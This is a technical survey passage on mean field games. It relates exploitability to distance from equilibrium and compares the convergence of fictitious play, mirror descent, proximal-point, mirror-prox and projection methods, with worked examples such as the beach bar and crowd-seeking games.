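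The logarithmic penalty in the beach bar game is better in this respect, because Pinsker's inequality gives α = 4 for any number of places. In the three-place version, fictitious play had an exploitability of 0.037 after five rounds, so the average crowd must have been within 0.096 of the equilibrium. The actual distance was 0.02.

### Monotone games without the bound

In the last row of the table, place 1 gives a constant reward of −δ, with δ = 0.0001. The rewards don't depend on the crowd, so the game is monotone, but not strongly monotone for any α. Exploitability is δp, so when the whole population is at place 1, exploitability is δ but the distance from equilibrium is 1, the largest possible. The equilibrium is still unique, so uniqueness alone doesn't guarantee that low exploitability means closeness to equilibrium.

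This is the choice between A and B from the section on matrix games, with a crowd in place of the row player. An error bound still holds, but it divides exploitability by δ, so it is weak when δ is small. A strongly monotone game with a tiny α has the same problem. If the payoff at place 1 is −αp, the whole population can be at place 1 with an exploitability of α.

### Which distance

Strong monotonicity only controls the distance used in its definition. Many proofs use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance players must move to turn one distribution into the other. With two places one unit apart, it equals the total variation distance, but in general the two can differ greatly.

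In another game that Bayraktar and colleagues study, players choose a position between −1 and 1. They earn their average distance from everyone else, minus half the square of their own position. The population is evenly spread in equilibrium, and α is 1 for the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the population instead gathers in 100 equal groups, 0.02 apart, with the outermost groups 0.01 from the ends. Players would need to move 0.005 on average to spread out evenly, and a player can gain at most 0.00005, by moving midway between two groups. But the total variation distance is 1, because an even spread puts none of the population on any 100 points.

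This matters when a computer replaces a continuous range of positions with a grid. The 100 groups are an exact equilibrium for players who may only use those 100 points. If a reward changes by at most K per unit of movement and every position is within h of a grid point, a player who leaves the grid gains at most Kh. By the square-root bound, the grid's equilibrium is then within √(Kh/α) of the true one. Here K is 2 and h is 0.01, so the bound is 0.14, while the actual distance is 0.005.

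### From distance to exploitability

The converse bound needs rewards that change gradually with the crowd, known as a Lipschitz condition. Suppose that the reward at every place changes by at most L times the total variation distance between two crowds, and let R be the difference between the best and worst rewards at equilibrium. If μ is at distance d from the equilibrium μ*, then

φ(μ) ≤ (2L + R) · d.

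Three changes add up to this bound. The best available reward rises by at most Ld compared with the equilibrium. The players' rewards fall by at most another Ld because the crowd has changed. A share d of the players may also be in worse places, which lowers the average reward by at most Rd. In the game with the constant reward −δ, L is 0 and R is δ, so the bound is exactly δp.

Without the Lipschitz condition, a population can be very close to equilibrium and still have very large exploitability. In the one-shot beach game with 100 places on a ring, the reward is −log μ(x) minus the distance from the bar. In equilibrium, the place farthest from the bar has less than 10⁻²² of the population. Moving that share elsewhere changes the distribution by less than 10⁻²², but it makes the reward at the empty place infinite, so exploitability is infinite too.

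### Variational inequalities and the Minty gap

The equilibrium condition, J(ν, μ*) ≤ J(μ*, μ*) for every ν, is a variational inequality. Solving a variational inequality means finding a point in a set where a given vector field doesn't point towards any other point of the set. Here the points are distributions, and the vector at each distribution lists the reward at each place. The largest amount by which a point violates the inequality is its Stampacchia gap, which in a mean field game equals its exploitability. *Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2023) calls this quantity the gap function, and *Descending Everest, Part III* (2026) calls it the strong gap.

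The squared-distance bound is also well known in this field. *A Variable-Metric Non-monotone Line Search Method for Mixed Variational Inequalities* (2026) states a version for gap functions smoothed by a penalty, like the one Marrinan and colleagues subtract from the Nikaido–Isoda function.

The Minty gap compares the same two strategies against a different crowd:

Minty gap of μ = max over ν of J(ν, ν) − J(μ, ν).

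The Minty gap is the largest amount, over all strategies ν, by which the average reward in a crowd playing ν exceeds the reward of a single player who still uses μ. In the two-place game, if a share q of the crowd goes to place 1, the crowd earns −q² on average, and a player who goes there with probability p earns −pq. The difference, q(p − q), is largest at q = p/2, so the Minty gap is p²/4, a quarter of the exploitability.

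Under monotonicity, the Minty gap is never larger than exploitability. With α = 0, the inequality with two brackets becomes

J(ν, ν) − J(μ, ν) ≤ J(ν, μ) − J(μ, μ),

and the right-hand side is at most φ(μ) for every ν. This fails for players who like crowds. If place 1 pays +p, then p = 0 is an equilibrium with exploitability 0. But if everyone else were at place 1, a player who stayed at place 0 would miss a reward of 1, so the Minty gap is 1.

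The Minty gap is useful because μ appears in its formula only as a player's strategy, not as the crowd. Since J(μ, ν) is linear in μ, the Minty gap of an average of distributions is at most the average of their Minty gaps, which isn't true of exploitability in general. Proofs about algorithms that average their past results, including the mirror-prox method of Bayraktar and colleagues, therefore often bound the Minty gap first and then convert it.

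### The conversion and its square root

To convert a Minty gap of ε into a bound on exploitability, suppose that a small fraction t of the population switches from μ to a best response ν. The new crowd is ρ = (1 − t)μ + tν. Its members differ from a player who uses μ only in the fraction t that switched, so the definition of the Minty gap gives

t · [J(ν, ρ) − J(μ, ρ)] ≤ ε.

The difference in brackets would be exactly φ(μ) if the crowd were still μ. Let D be the largest distance between two places, and suppose that rewards change by at most L per unit of Wasserstein distance. The switch moves a fraction t of players by at most D each, so each of the two averages changes by at most LDt. This gives t · (φ(μ) − 2LDt) ≤ ε, or

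φ(μ) ≤ ε/t + 2LDt.

A small t makes the first term large and a large t makes the second one large. The best choice is t = √(ε/(2LD)), which gives

φ(μ) ≤ 2√(2LDε).

Since t cannot exceed 1, this requires ε ≤ 2LD. The conversion works without monotonicity, which the proof never uses.

The bound on exploitability needs the square root of the Minty gap. In the game where place 1 pays 1/2 − p, at a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium, the Minty gap is 0.0025, exploitability is 0.06 and the bound is 0.14. As the distance shrinks to zero, the ratio of exploitability to the square root of the Minty gap approaches 1, so no constant times the Minty gap can bound exploitability in every game.

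In other games the bound is far too loose. In one experiment, Bayraktar and colleagues let players choose a position between −2 and 2, with higher rewards for positions near −1 and 1 and for positions on the opposite side of zero from the average player. Exploitability and the Minty gap were of similar size, but the bound on exploitability was much larger.

For a strongly monotone game, it is better to go straight from the Minty gap to the distance. Take ν halfway between μ and the equilibrium μ*, so that ν is at half the distance, d/2, from μ*. The argument for the square-root bound, applied to ν, gives

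J(μ*, ν) − J(ν, ν) ≥ α · (d/2)².

Since ν is an equal mixture of μ and μ*, J(ν, ν) lies midway between J(μ, ν) and J(μ*, ν). So J(ν, ν) − J(μ, ν) is also at least αd²/4, and a Minty gap of ε implies d ≤ 2√(ε/α). With α, L and D all equal to 1 and ε = 0.0001, the distance is at most 0.02. Converting the gap to exploitability first and then to distance would give a weaker bound of 0.17, because that route takes the square root twice.

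### Games that unfold over time

The November 2026 paper by Bayraktar and colleagues extends the conversion to games in continuous time. Players move for a duration T, collect rewards along the way and receive a final reward at the end. The crowd may affect rewards but not how players move. If rewards change by at most L times the sum of the absolute differences between two crowds, a Minty gap of ε implies

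exploitability ≤ 4√((1 + T)Lε),

provided that ε is at most 4L(1 + T). The derivation is the same as before. If a fraction t of the population switches policy, the crowd changes by at most 2t at any moment, so rewards change by at most 2Lt. Two policies are involved, so the difference between their rewards changes by at most 4Lt for each unit of time, and by the same amount at the end. The total, 4Lt(1 + T), replaces 2LDt. For T = 0, the bound is the same as in the one-shot game.

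The guarantee weakens as the game gets longer. With L = 1 and T = 15, a Minty gap of 0.0001 guarantees only that exploitability is at most 0.16.

The square-root bound on distance also carries over, with the squared distance added up over time and at the end. If α = 1 and exploitability is 0.01, the crowd could be 0.1 away from its equilibrium path for one unit of time, or 0.2 away for a quarter of a unit. All equilibria still produce the same path of distributions, but Bayraktar and colleagues point out that their strong monotonicity condition controls only the population's distribution at each time, not its policy.

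### Rarely visited states

Suppose that players in the two-place game must leave place 1 through one of two exits, one free and one that costs 5. A policy goes to place 1 with probability p and takes the costly exit with probability s. Its exploitability is

φ = p² + 5ps.

At p = 0, exploitability is zero for every s, so the policy is an equilibrium even if it always picks the worse exit. At p = 0.0001, always picking that exit adds only 0.0005 to exploitability.

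If a share m of the population reaches a state, the players there can gain at most φ/m each by acting better from then on. This is because a player who changed behaviour only in that state would gain, on average, m times the gain made there, and no deviation gains more than φ. With φ = 0.001 and m = 0.0001, the limit is 10, which in many games is more than any player could gain anyway. Perrin and colleagues preferred exploitability because it weights states by how much of the population reaches them, which is an advantage when judging the whole population but not when judging behaviour in one state.

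Bad behaviour in unvisited states has different consequences in games with few players. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) describes the problem of empty threats. Suppose player 1 can stop, which gives both players 0, or continue and let player 2 choose between 1 for each and −1 for each. If player 2 plans to choose −1, player 1 does best to stop. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so their exploitability is 0. But player 2 would have no reason to carry out the threat if player 1 continued, and both players get 0 when they could get 1.

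In a mean field game, one player's deviation doesn't change the population distribution, so nobody has a reason to react, and an empty place contains nobody who could carry out a threat. The policy at an empty place starts to matter when the population doesn't behave as predicted. If an accident put 30% of the players at place 1 and they all took the costly exit, the average loss over the whole population would be 1.5. Exploitability computed from the original starting distribution doesn't detect this, so a policy meant for several starting distributions needs a separate test for each.

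The standard remedy in sequential games is to assume that players make small mistakes. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) explains that every action then has a small minimum probability, so play reaches every part of the game. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as the minimum shrinks to zero. In the two-place game, a minimum of 0.01 would send at least 1% of players to place 1. If exploitability in this modified game were below 0.001, players at place 1 could take the worse exit at most 2 percentage points more often than the minimum.

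The remedy is less effective for states that take several mistakes to reach. In *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), the minimum probability of a sequence of k actions is the minimum for one action raised to the power k. With a minimum of 0.01, a state six mistakes away might be reached once in 10¹² games, so an error there would barely change exploitability even in the modified game.

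### Distributions and policies

Two policies can also differ in states that everyone visits and still produce the same distribution. Suppose that half the population is at each of two places, and that the reward at each place is minus the share of the population there. The distribution stays the same whether everyone stays put or everyone swaps places at every step, although these two policies never choose the same action. Without a penalty for moving, both are equilibria. With a penalty of 0.001 per move, swapping has an exploitability of 0.001 per step, but its distribution is still exactly the equilibrium one.

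Conversely, similar policies produce similar distributions, at least over a few steps. If the crowd doesn't affect how players move and two policies differ by at most η in total variation in every state, their distributions after n steps differ by at most nη.

*MF-OML* (Hu and Zhang, 2024) uses a stronger condition that distinguishes staying from swapping. The condition is strong monotonicity in the joint distribution of states and actions, with the sum of squared differences as the squared distance. It holds, for example, if an action's reward falls in proportion to the share of players who take it in the same state. The square-root bound then limits how far the shares of players taking each action in each state can be from their equilibrium values.

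Even then, the result barely constrains the policy in rarely visited states, because computing the policy from the joint distribution of states and actions requires dividing by the share of players in the state. If 0.1% of the population is in a state, an error of 0.1% in the joint distribution could mean that everyone there takes the wrong action. Where the share is zero, the division is impossible, so Bayraktar and colleagues fill in an arbitrary policy, which doesn't weaken their guarantee on exploitability.

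A similar limit applies to measures designed to compare policies. In *Self-fictitious-play for Potential Monotone Ergodic Mean-field Games*, Bai, Laurière and colleagues (2026) study games with no end and use the Lasry–Lions divergence to measure how far apart two policies are. When the divergence is zero, the two policies typically agree almost everywhere under the population's distribution, but they can still differ in places that nobody visits.

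A curved cost of movement penalises every departure from the best speed, which allows stronger conclusions about policies. For a class of such games with random disturbances, Bayraktar and colleagues also bound the squared difference between the speeds their algorithm chooses and the equilibrium speeds. They average this difference over the computed population, so this bound too gives little weight to places that few players reach.

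## Crowd movement models: mirror descent and later methods for monotone games

Fictitious play computes a new best response in every round and has to store the average policy and average crowd as well as the latest ones. *Scaling Mean Field Games by Online Mirror Descent* (Perolat, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) replaces the best response with gradual adjustments to a single policy. The paper uses this method to simulate crowds that leave a building or follow a moving attraction.

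### One round of online mirror descent

Each round has four steps:

1. Move the population forward under the current policy π to find the crowd μ^π that it produces.
2. Evaluate π against this crowd, working backwards from the last step. The value of action a in state x at step n is Q_n(x, a) = r(x, a, μ_n) + Σ_y p(y | x, a) Σ_b π(b | y) Q_{n+1}(y, b).
3. Add α · Q_n(x, a) to a running total y_n(x, a), where α is the step size.
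4. Set the new policy with a softmax, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(y_n(x, a)).

The second step resembles a best-response calculation, but it averages over the policy's own next actions instead of taking the best one. An action whose total is log 2 higher than another's gets twice its probability, so the policy changes gradually and never gives an action zero probability.

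In the three-place beach game, the bar's payoff is 1 higher than that of the other places when the crowd is evenly spread. Each round of mirror descent multiplies this difference by 1 − α, so it halves every round if α is 0.5. The table compares the result with fictitious play.

| Round | Share at the bar, mirror descent | Exploitability, mirror descent | Exploitability, fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
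| Start | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.121 | 0.788 |
| 3 | 0.545 | 0.057 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.561 | 0.027 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0.568 | 0.013 | 0.037 |

With a step size of α = 2, the difference flips between 1 and −1 forever, and with a larger α it grows. In randomly generated games, Perolat and colleagues found that α = 1 could be unstable, while α = 0.1 consistently gave fast convergence.

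### Convergence and strictness

Perolat and colleagues proved convergence for a continuous-time version. They track a distance H between the equilibrium policy π* and the current policy π. With the softmax, H is the KL divergence between the two policies in each state, weighted by the equilibrium crowd μ*. Its rate of change simplifies to

dH/dt = −[J(π*, μ^π) − J(π, μ^π)].

The bracket is a player's gain from switching to the equilibrium policy while the crowd still follows π, so it is at most the exploitability of π. It is also the sum of two parts:

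- what a player would lose by using π in the equilibrium crowd, which is never negative;
- minus the Lasry–Lions sum for the two crowds, which is never negative in a monotone game.

The theorem requires the Lasry–Lions sum to be strictly negative whenever two policies produce different crowds. H then keeps falling until π produces the equilibrium crowd and earns as much against that crowd as π* does, so π is also an equilibrium.

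Without strict monotonicity, the crowd may not converge to the equilibrium, as rock-paper-scissors shows. When a whole crowd plays it, the Lasry–Lions sum is always zero, as in the mean field version of Wang's game, and so is the gain from switching to equal probabilities. If the crowd updates continuously, H therefore never changes and the crowd circles the equilibrium forever. If it updates in separate rounds, it moves away from the equilibrium. With α = 0.4, each round takes a crowd near the equilibrium about 2.6% further from it.

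The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Perolat and colleagues doubt that one exists in general. The two-place congestion game is strongly monotone, but in continuous time the share p at place 1 shrinks only as 1/t, and exploitability shrinks as 1/t².

### Experiments with large crowds

In the building model, people start evenly spread over 20 floors of 200 by 200 cells and want to reach the ground floor while avoiding crowds. Each floor has two staircases in opposite corners, so everyone has to cross it to reach the next staircase. In another model, the crowd follows a point that moves in a random direction five times on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Players can react to each move, so a state has to include the point's moves so far. In a third model, four populations chase each other in a cycle.

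| Model | States | Pairs of state and action | Memory, mirror descent | Memory, fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 8 billion | 56 billion | 0.21 TB | 0.42 TB |
| Moving point | 273 billion | 1.09 trillion | 5 TB | 10 TB |
| Four populations, medium size | 50 million | 200 million | 0.93 GB | 1.9 GB |

Mirror descent needs half the memory of fictitious play because it stores one running total and one crowd rather than two policies and two crowds. Its exploitability also fell faster in the building and in the chase than that of two versions of fictitious play, one with shrinking weights for new best responses and one with constant weights. For the largest model, Perolat and colleagues plotted exploitability only for mirror descent and compared the two methods on a smaller version. Checking exploitability is practical even at this scale because the best response takes one more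 backward pass, which requires about as much computation as the evaluation in step 2.

### Averages and neural networks

In the rock-paper-scissors crowd, the average of the circling policies approaches the equilibrium, even though the latest policy never does. A program that stores policies in a table can return this average, but neural networks are hard to average. A program that uses them could keep every past network and let each player pick one at random, but a thousand rounds would require storing a thousand networks. It could also train another network to imitate the average, as one of the OpenSpiel methods listed by Laurière and colleagues does, but this adds imitation errors. If the latest policy converges, the program can discard the earlier ones.

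The running total in mirror descent raises a similar problem because it is a sum of many value functions. But the policy is a softmax of this total, so log π(a | x) equals the total y(x, a) minus a number that is the same for every action in state x. The next policy is therefore proportional to π(a | x) · e^(αQ(x, a)), which can be computed from the current policy and its values alone. Munchausen mirror descent, which Laurière and colleagues also list, uses this identity.

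### Regularized exploitability

The bonus for randomness that policy gradient methods use in small poker games can also stop the circling here. This entropy regularization replaces the total reward J(π, μ) by

J_τ(π, μ) = J(π, μ) + τ · (expected entropy of the player's action probabilities, added up over the steps),

where τ > 0 is called the temperature. The best response becomes a softmax, which changes gradually with the crowd instead of jumping between actions. In the rock-paper-scissors crowd, the bonus turns the circles into inward spirals if the steps are small enough. The equilibrium there stays the same, because equal probabilities already have the highest entropy.

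In most games the bonus moves the equilibrium. In the two-place game, the ordinary equilibrium is p = 0, whereas the regularized equilibrium satisfies p/(1 − p) = e^(−p/τ). Regularized exploitability is the most a player can gain in J_τ by deviating, and is zero at the regularized equilibrium.

| Temperature τ | Regularized equilibrium p | Its ordinary exploitability | Regularized exploitability of p = 0 |
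|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.161 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.163 | 0.027 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

An equilibrium of the regularized game is exploitable under the original rewards, and vice versa, so an exploitability score has to state which rewards it uses. Entropy is at most log A for A actions, so over T steps ordinary exploitability is at most regularized exploitability plus τ · T · log A, where τ is the temperature. With 15 steps and three actions, the extra term is 16.5τ, so guaranteeing ordinary exploitability of at most 0.01 by this bound requires a temperature below about 0.0006. Lower temperatures weaken the stabilising effect and slow the algorithm down.

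The entropy bonus can also be part of the model. In *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games*, Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2025) study players who estimate the values of their actions with random errors. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the players' choices again follow a softmax. They compare equilibria in which players expect to keep playing the current policy, to play perfectly from the next step on, or to collect entropy bonuses. These equilibria coincide in one-shot games but can differ in longer ones, and all of them approach an ordinary equilibrium as the temperature falls. In such a model, positive ordinary exploitability measures how imperfect the players are, and the test of an algorithm is how closely it solves the model's own equilibrium condition.

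### The proximal-point method

Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games*, use regularization without keeping its bias. They penalise the distance from the latest policy instead of rewarding randomness. Given σₖ, the next policy σₖ₊₁ is the π that maximises

J(π, μₖ₊₁) − λ · D(π, σₖ),

where μₖ₊₁ is the crowd that σₖ₊₁ itself produces and D adds up the KL divergence from σₖ over the states that π visits. If the policy stops moving, the penalty is zero and no longer affects the choice, so the policy is an equilibrium of the original game.

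Each update is itself a regularized mean field game, because the new policy must respond to the crowd it produces. Isobe and colleagues solve this game with a regularized form of mirror descent. If the step size η is small enough, each round multiplies the distance from the solution by at most 1 − λη/2. In practice they run a limited number of rounds, make the result the new reference policy and repeat. In experiments this procedure converged to the unregularized equilibrium.

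They prove that the distance from σₖ to the set of equilibria tends to zero in monotone games, even if the game is not strictly monotone. The theorem assumes that the crowd doesn't affect movement, that rewards change gradually with the crowd, that every state is reachable, and that the initial policy gives every action positive probability. The exponential rate applies only to the regularized game inside each update, and the theorem gives no rate for the updates themselves.

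Isobe and colleagues show that every update brings the policy closer to any equilibrium in KL divergence. The reduction comes from the new policy's loss against the equilibrium crowd and from the size of the update. In the rock-paper-scissors crowd, every policy earns 0 against the equilibrium crowd, so the reduction comes only from the size of the update. With λ = 2.5 (a step size of 0.4), each update brings a crowd near the equilibrium about 2.6% closer to it. The proof in the 2024 version uses only the loss and relies on an inequality that fails in this game, so a complete proof must also use the size of the update.

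### Methods with guaranteed rates

Hu and Zhang represent the crowd by d, the share of the population in each state taking each action at each step. When the crowd doesn't affect how players move between states, the valid values of d form a convex set defined by linear constraints. Their algorithm, MF-OMI-FBS, moves d a small step in the direction of the rewards, then finds the nearest valid point by solving a quadratic program.

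This fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, so when the game is only monotone, Hu and Zhang subtract η · d from the rewards to make it strongly monotone. Over T steps, this changes exploitability by at most 2Tη. For a target exploitability of ε, they set η to ε/(4T), which limits the change to ε/2. The algorithm then needs on the order of ε^(−2) · log(1/ε) rounds, and the user has to choose ε in advance. If the game is already strongly monotone, the rewards don't need to change and the number of rounds grows only like log(1/ε).

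A convergence bound with a good rate can still be weak because of its constants. For example, a game with 100 places and three actions is strongly monotone if the reward is minus the share of players who are in the same place and take the same action. Yet the theorem guarantees a tenfold reduction in exploitability only after about 207,000 rounds. Its step size is far smaller than this game requires, since a step size of 1 would solve the game in a single round.

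MF-OML, the learning version, is not given the rewards or movement probabilities. In each episode, one randomly chosen player explores while the others follow the current policy. Hu and Zhang show that the exploitabilities over M episodes sum to at most order M^(3/4) under strong monotonicity and M^(11/12) under plain monotonicity, plus an error that depends on the number of players. Under these bounds, ignoring that error and logarithmic factors, cutting the average exploitability tenfold takes 10,000 times as many episodes in strongly monotone games and 10^12 times as many in merely monotone ones.

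Bayraktar and colleagues avoid changing the rewards by looking one step ahead. In a one-shot game, a round of their KL Mirror-Prox method starts from a crowd μₖ and makes two updates:

νₖ(x) ∝ μₖ(x) · e^(λ r(x, μₖ)), then μₖ₊₁(x) ∝ μₖ(x) · e^(λ r(x, νₖ)).

The crowd νₖ is the one that a mirror descent step would produce. The method uses it only to calculate rewards, then applies those rewards to the original crowd. In the rock-paper-scissors example with λ = 0.4, the crowd then moves inward by 2.6% per round instead of outward by 2.6%. The two updates are the first two rounds of solving a proximal-point step by repeated substitution, which is why together they have almost the same effect as that step.

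For the average of the crowds νₖ, Bayraktar and colleagues first bound the Minty gap by a term of order 1/K after K rounds. The conversion to exploitability takes a square root, so with N places and an even initial spread it is at most

2√(2LD · log N / (λK)),

where L is how fast rewards can change with the crowd, D is the largest distance between two places, and λ must be below 1/(LD). With 100 places, L = D = 1 and λ = 0.9, a guarantee of 0.01 takes about 409,000 rounds. The number of places enters only through its logarithm.

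The latest crowd μₖ also converges if the game is strongly monotone, and the rate is eventually geometric if the equilibrium has people in every place. In the two-place game, the equilibrium has everyone in one place. The share at the other shrinks as 1/(λk) because the reward difference between the places shrinks with it. With λ = 0.5, exploitability is only about 0.000004 after 1,000 rounds. Hu and Zhang's projection would cut the share by a constant factor in each round.

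The November 2026 paper by Bayraktar and colleagues extends the method to games over time, again without computing best responses. The average over rounds may describe a crowd that no policy can produce. In games with finitely many states, they correct this by keeping the average's action probabilities in each state and recalculating the crowd from the start. The corrected average has an exploitability of order K^(−1/2).

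Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, give a rate for the latest iterate. Their method is similar to Hu and Zhang's, but it pulls each round back towards the starting point ρ₀:

ρₖ₊₁ = Π[(1 − βₖ)ρₖ + βₖρ₀ + αₖ · r(ρₖ)].

Here ρ holds the same shares as d, r(ρₖ) lists the rewards, and Π finds the nearest valid point. The pull βₖ shrinks like 1/k and the step size αₖ like 1/√k. The method needs no target accuracy, and if there are several equilibria, it converges to the one whose shares are closest to ρ₀.

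Aydın and colleagues bound the tangential residual, the length of the part of the reward vector that the constraints do not cancel, by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√K. A deviation changes ρ by a distance of at most √(2T) over T steps, so exploitability is at most √(2T) times the residual and shrinks at the same rate. They also construct a game in which the residual falls no faster. The constants are again large. With 100 places, three actions, 15 steps and rewards that change by at most the distance between two crowds, the bound guarantees an exploitability of 0.01 only after about 2 × 10^15 rounds.

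| Method | Monotonicity required | What converges | Rounds for exploitability ε, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, continuous time | Plain | Average | 1/ε (learning time) |
| Mirror descent, continuous time | Strict | Latest policy | No rate |
| Proximal point | Plain | Latest policy | No rate |
| MF-OMI-FBS | Plain | Latest policy | ε^(−2) · log(1/ε) |
| MF-OMI-FBS | Strong | Latest policy | log(1/ε) |
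| KL Mirror-Prox | Plain | Average | ε^(−2) |
| Anchored projection (Aydın and colleagues) | Plain | Latest policy | ε^(−2) |

The amount of computation per round differs between methods. Mirror-Prox in a one-shot game needs two reward calculations and a rescaling each round, while the projection methods solve a quadratic program.

Most of these theorems also don't cover the beach bar game. The proximal-point method and every method below it in the table require rewards that change gradually with the crowd, but the beach bar reward contains a logarithm, which does not. *Bregman-Projected Mirror Methods for Regularized Stationary Mean-Field Games* (Al Abdulaziz, Ashrafyan and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes logarithmic crowd terms from its theory. Perolat and colleagues capped the size of the logarithm at 40 in the building model, so its rewards technically meet the requirement. But those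 rewards can still change at a rate of e^40, or about 2 × 10^17, so the bounds would be useless.

### How software libraries report exploitability

Because the guarantees are loose, users judge a run by computing the exploitability of its policies. *MFGLib* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-source Python library that includes standard mean field games, several algorithms and tools for tuning their settings automatically. The library's solver returns every policy it produced, the exploitability of each and the running time.

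MFGLib's online documentation, *A Library for Mean-Field Games*, runs mirror descent on a small beach bar game with four places. Exploitability falls from 0.932 for random movement to 0.0024 after 100 rounds, which the documentation describes as a fairly good approximation. If the crowd term is −log μ(x), as in Perrin and colleagues' version, the square-root bound implies that the crowd is within √(0.0024/4), or about 0.025, of its equilibrium distribution at every step.

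Names for exploitability vary in this field too. OpenSpiel computes the exploitability of a mean field policy in a file called nash_conv.py, and Hu and Zhang use "NashConv" to mean an average over players.

Researchers can also use exploitability to compare methods that learn from samples with exact ones. *Bench-MFG* (2026), a benchmark for games in which the crowd's distribution stays constant, ran fictitious play on a beach bar game with best responses that were either computed exactly or learned with one of two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and DQN. It used the full model of the game to calculate exploitability for all three versions. They ended with similar exploitability but differed in how they reached it and in how much their results varied.

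## Crowd-seeking and cyclic games: exploitability without monotonicity

The convergence guarantees for fictitious play and mirror descent require monotone rewards, as when crowding makes a place less attractive. In other games, crowding can make a place more attractive. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a herd of hunting animals that could gather at any one of several hunting grounds. Exploitability is defined the same way in such games and is still zero exactly at the equilibria. But there may be several equilibria, and an algorithm may not reach any of them.

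### Two places that reward a crowd

Suppose players choose once between two places, 0 and 1, and receive a reward equal to the share of the population at the place they choose. If a share p chooses place 1, the reward is p there and 1 − p at place 0. For two crowds with shares p and q at place 1, the Lasry–Lions sum is 2(p − q)². This is positive whenever the crowds differ, so the game is not monotone.

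For p of at least 1/2, the best response is place 1, which pays p, while the average player earns p² + (1 − p)². Exploitability is therefore

φ = p − p² − (1 − p)² = (2p − 1)(1 − p).

Exploitability is zero at p = 1/2 and p = 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.125 at p = 3/4. By symmetry, p = 0 is also an equilibrium. The formula is half the gain in the three-player heads-or-tails game, which also rewards players for joining the majority. Fictitious play from p = 0.6 goes as follows.

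| Round | Share at place 1 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.080 |
| 9 | 0.960 | 0.037 |
| 99 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Place 1 always has the larger share, so it is the best response in every round and the average crowd moves steadily towards p = 1. Exploitability peaks at p = 3/4, so it rises by half before it falls. In continuous time, the share at place 0 is 0.4/t, which gives t · φ = 0.4 − 0.32/t. This grows from 0.08 to almost 0.4, whereas in a monotone game t · φ can never rise. Exploitability still ends up falling as 1/t, but with a constant five times the initial 0.08, so stopping the run when exploitability rose would have been premature. Monotonicity is therefore sufficient for a steady decrease but not necessary for convergence.

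Zero exploitability doesn't show which equilibrium the players have reached, either. Everyone earns 1 when the whole population is in one place and only 1/2 when it splits evenly, yet exploitability is zero in both cases. Exploitability is also the same, 0.0098, at p = 0.51 and p = 0.99, although the average rewards are 0.50 and 0.98. Fictitious play would move both crowds towards p = 1, which takes the first away from its nearest equilibrium, the even split, and the second towards its nearest. With n places there are 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria (1,023 for ten places), because the population can split evenly over any nonempty set of places.

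### Potential games

Fictitious play succeeds here because the game has a potential F, half the sum of the squared shares, whose slope gives the rewards. If a round gives the new best response a weight of δ, the crowd moves a fraction δ of the way towards it, and to first order F rises by δ times the gap between the best reward and the average reward. That gap is φ. When rewards change gradually with the crowd, the error in this estimate is at most Cδ² for some constant C, so

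F(new crowd) ≥ F(old crowd) + δφ − Cδ².

In round k, δ is about 1/k. The sum of 1/k² is finite and F is bounded, so the sum of φₖ/k over all rounds is also finite. Since the sum of 1/k is infinite, exploitability cannot stay above any positive level forever. It also cannot keep falling toward zero and climbing back to a fixed positive level, because it changes by at most a constant times 1/k per round, so each climb would add at least a fixed amount to the finite sum of φₖ/k. Exploitability therefore tends to zero in every one-shot game with a potential of this kind, whether or not the game is monotone.

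In a monotone potential game, a small exploitability φ also means that the population has nearly maximised the potential. Bonnans and colleagues prove that if the potential is concave when written in rewards, exploitability equals the primal–dual gap, which is an upper bound on how far the potential is below its maximum. This bound fails in the crowd-seeking game, whose potential F is convex. At the even split, φ is zero but F is at its minimum of 1/4, while its maximum of 1/2 is at p = 0 and p = 1.

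### Rock-paper-scissors with a costlier loss

In the next game, a population plays rock-paper-scissors against itself. A win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −b, so the payoffs are:

- rock: μ(scissors) − b · μ(paper)
- paper: μ(rock) − b · μ(scissors)
- scissors: μ(paper) − b · μ(rock)

The only equilibrium, for any positive b, is for a third of the population to choose each action. To test monotonicity, let z be the difference between two crowds. Each pair of actions adds (1 − b) times the product of their two entries in z to the Lasry–Lions sum. The entries of z add up to zero, so the three products add up to minus half the sum of their squares, and the Lasry–Lions sum is

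−((1 − b)/2) · Σₓ z(x)².

The game is therefore strongly monotone for b < 1, with α = (1 − b)/2 for the Euclidean distance. For b = 1 the sum is always zero, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone. For b > 1 the sum is positive for any two different crowds.

To follow fictitious play in continuous time, let V be the best payoff available against the average crowd. Suppose that paper is currently the best response. The average crowd then moves towards all-paper at rate 1/t, and paper earns 0 against paper, so V moves towards 0 at the same rate:

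dV/dt = −V/t, which gives V(t) = V(1)/t.

The same holds when rock or scissors is the best response. What this implies for exploitability depends on b:

- **b < 1.** The three payoffs add up to 1 − b, so V can't fall below (1 − b)/3. It reaches this value after a finite time, and the crowd is then exactly at the equilibrium.
- **b = 1.** The average payoff is always zero, so exploitability equals V and falls as 1/t.
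- **b > 1.** The average payoff is −(b − 1) times the sum of the products μ(x)μ(y) over the three pairs of actions. V tends to zero, so exploitability tends to (b − 1) times that sum, which never gets close to zero.

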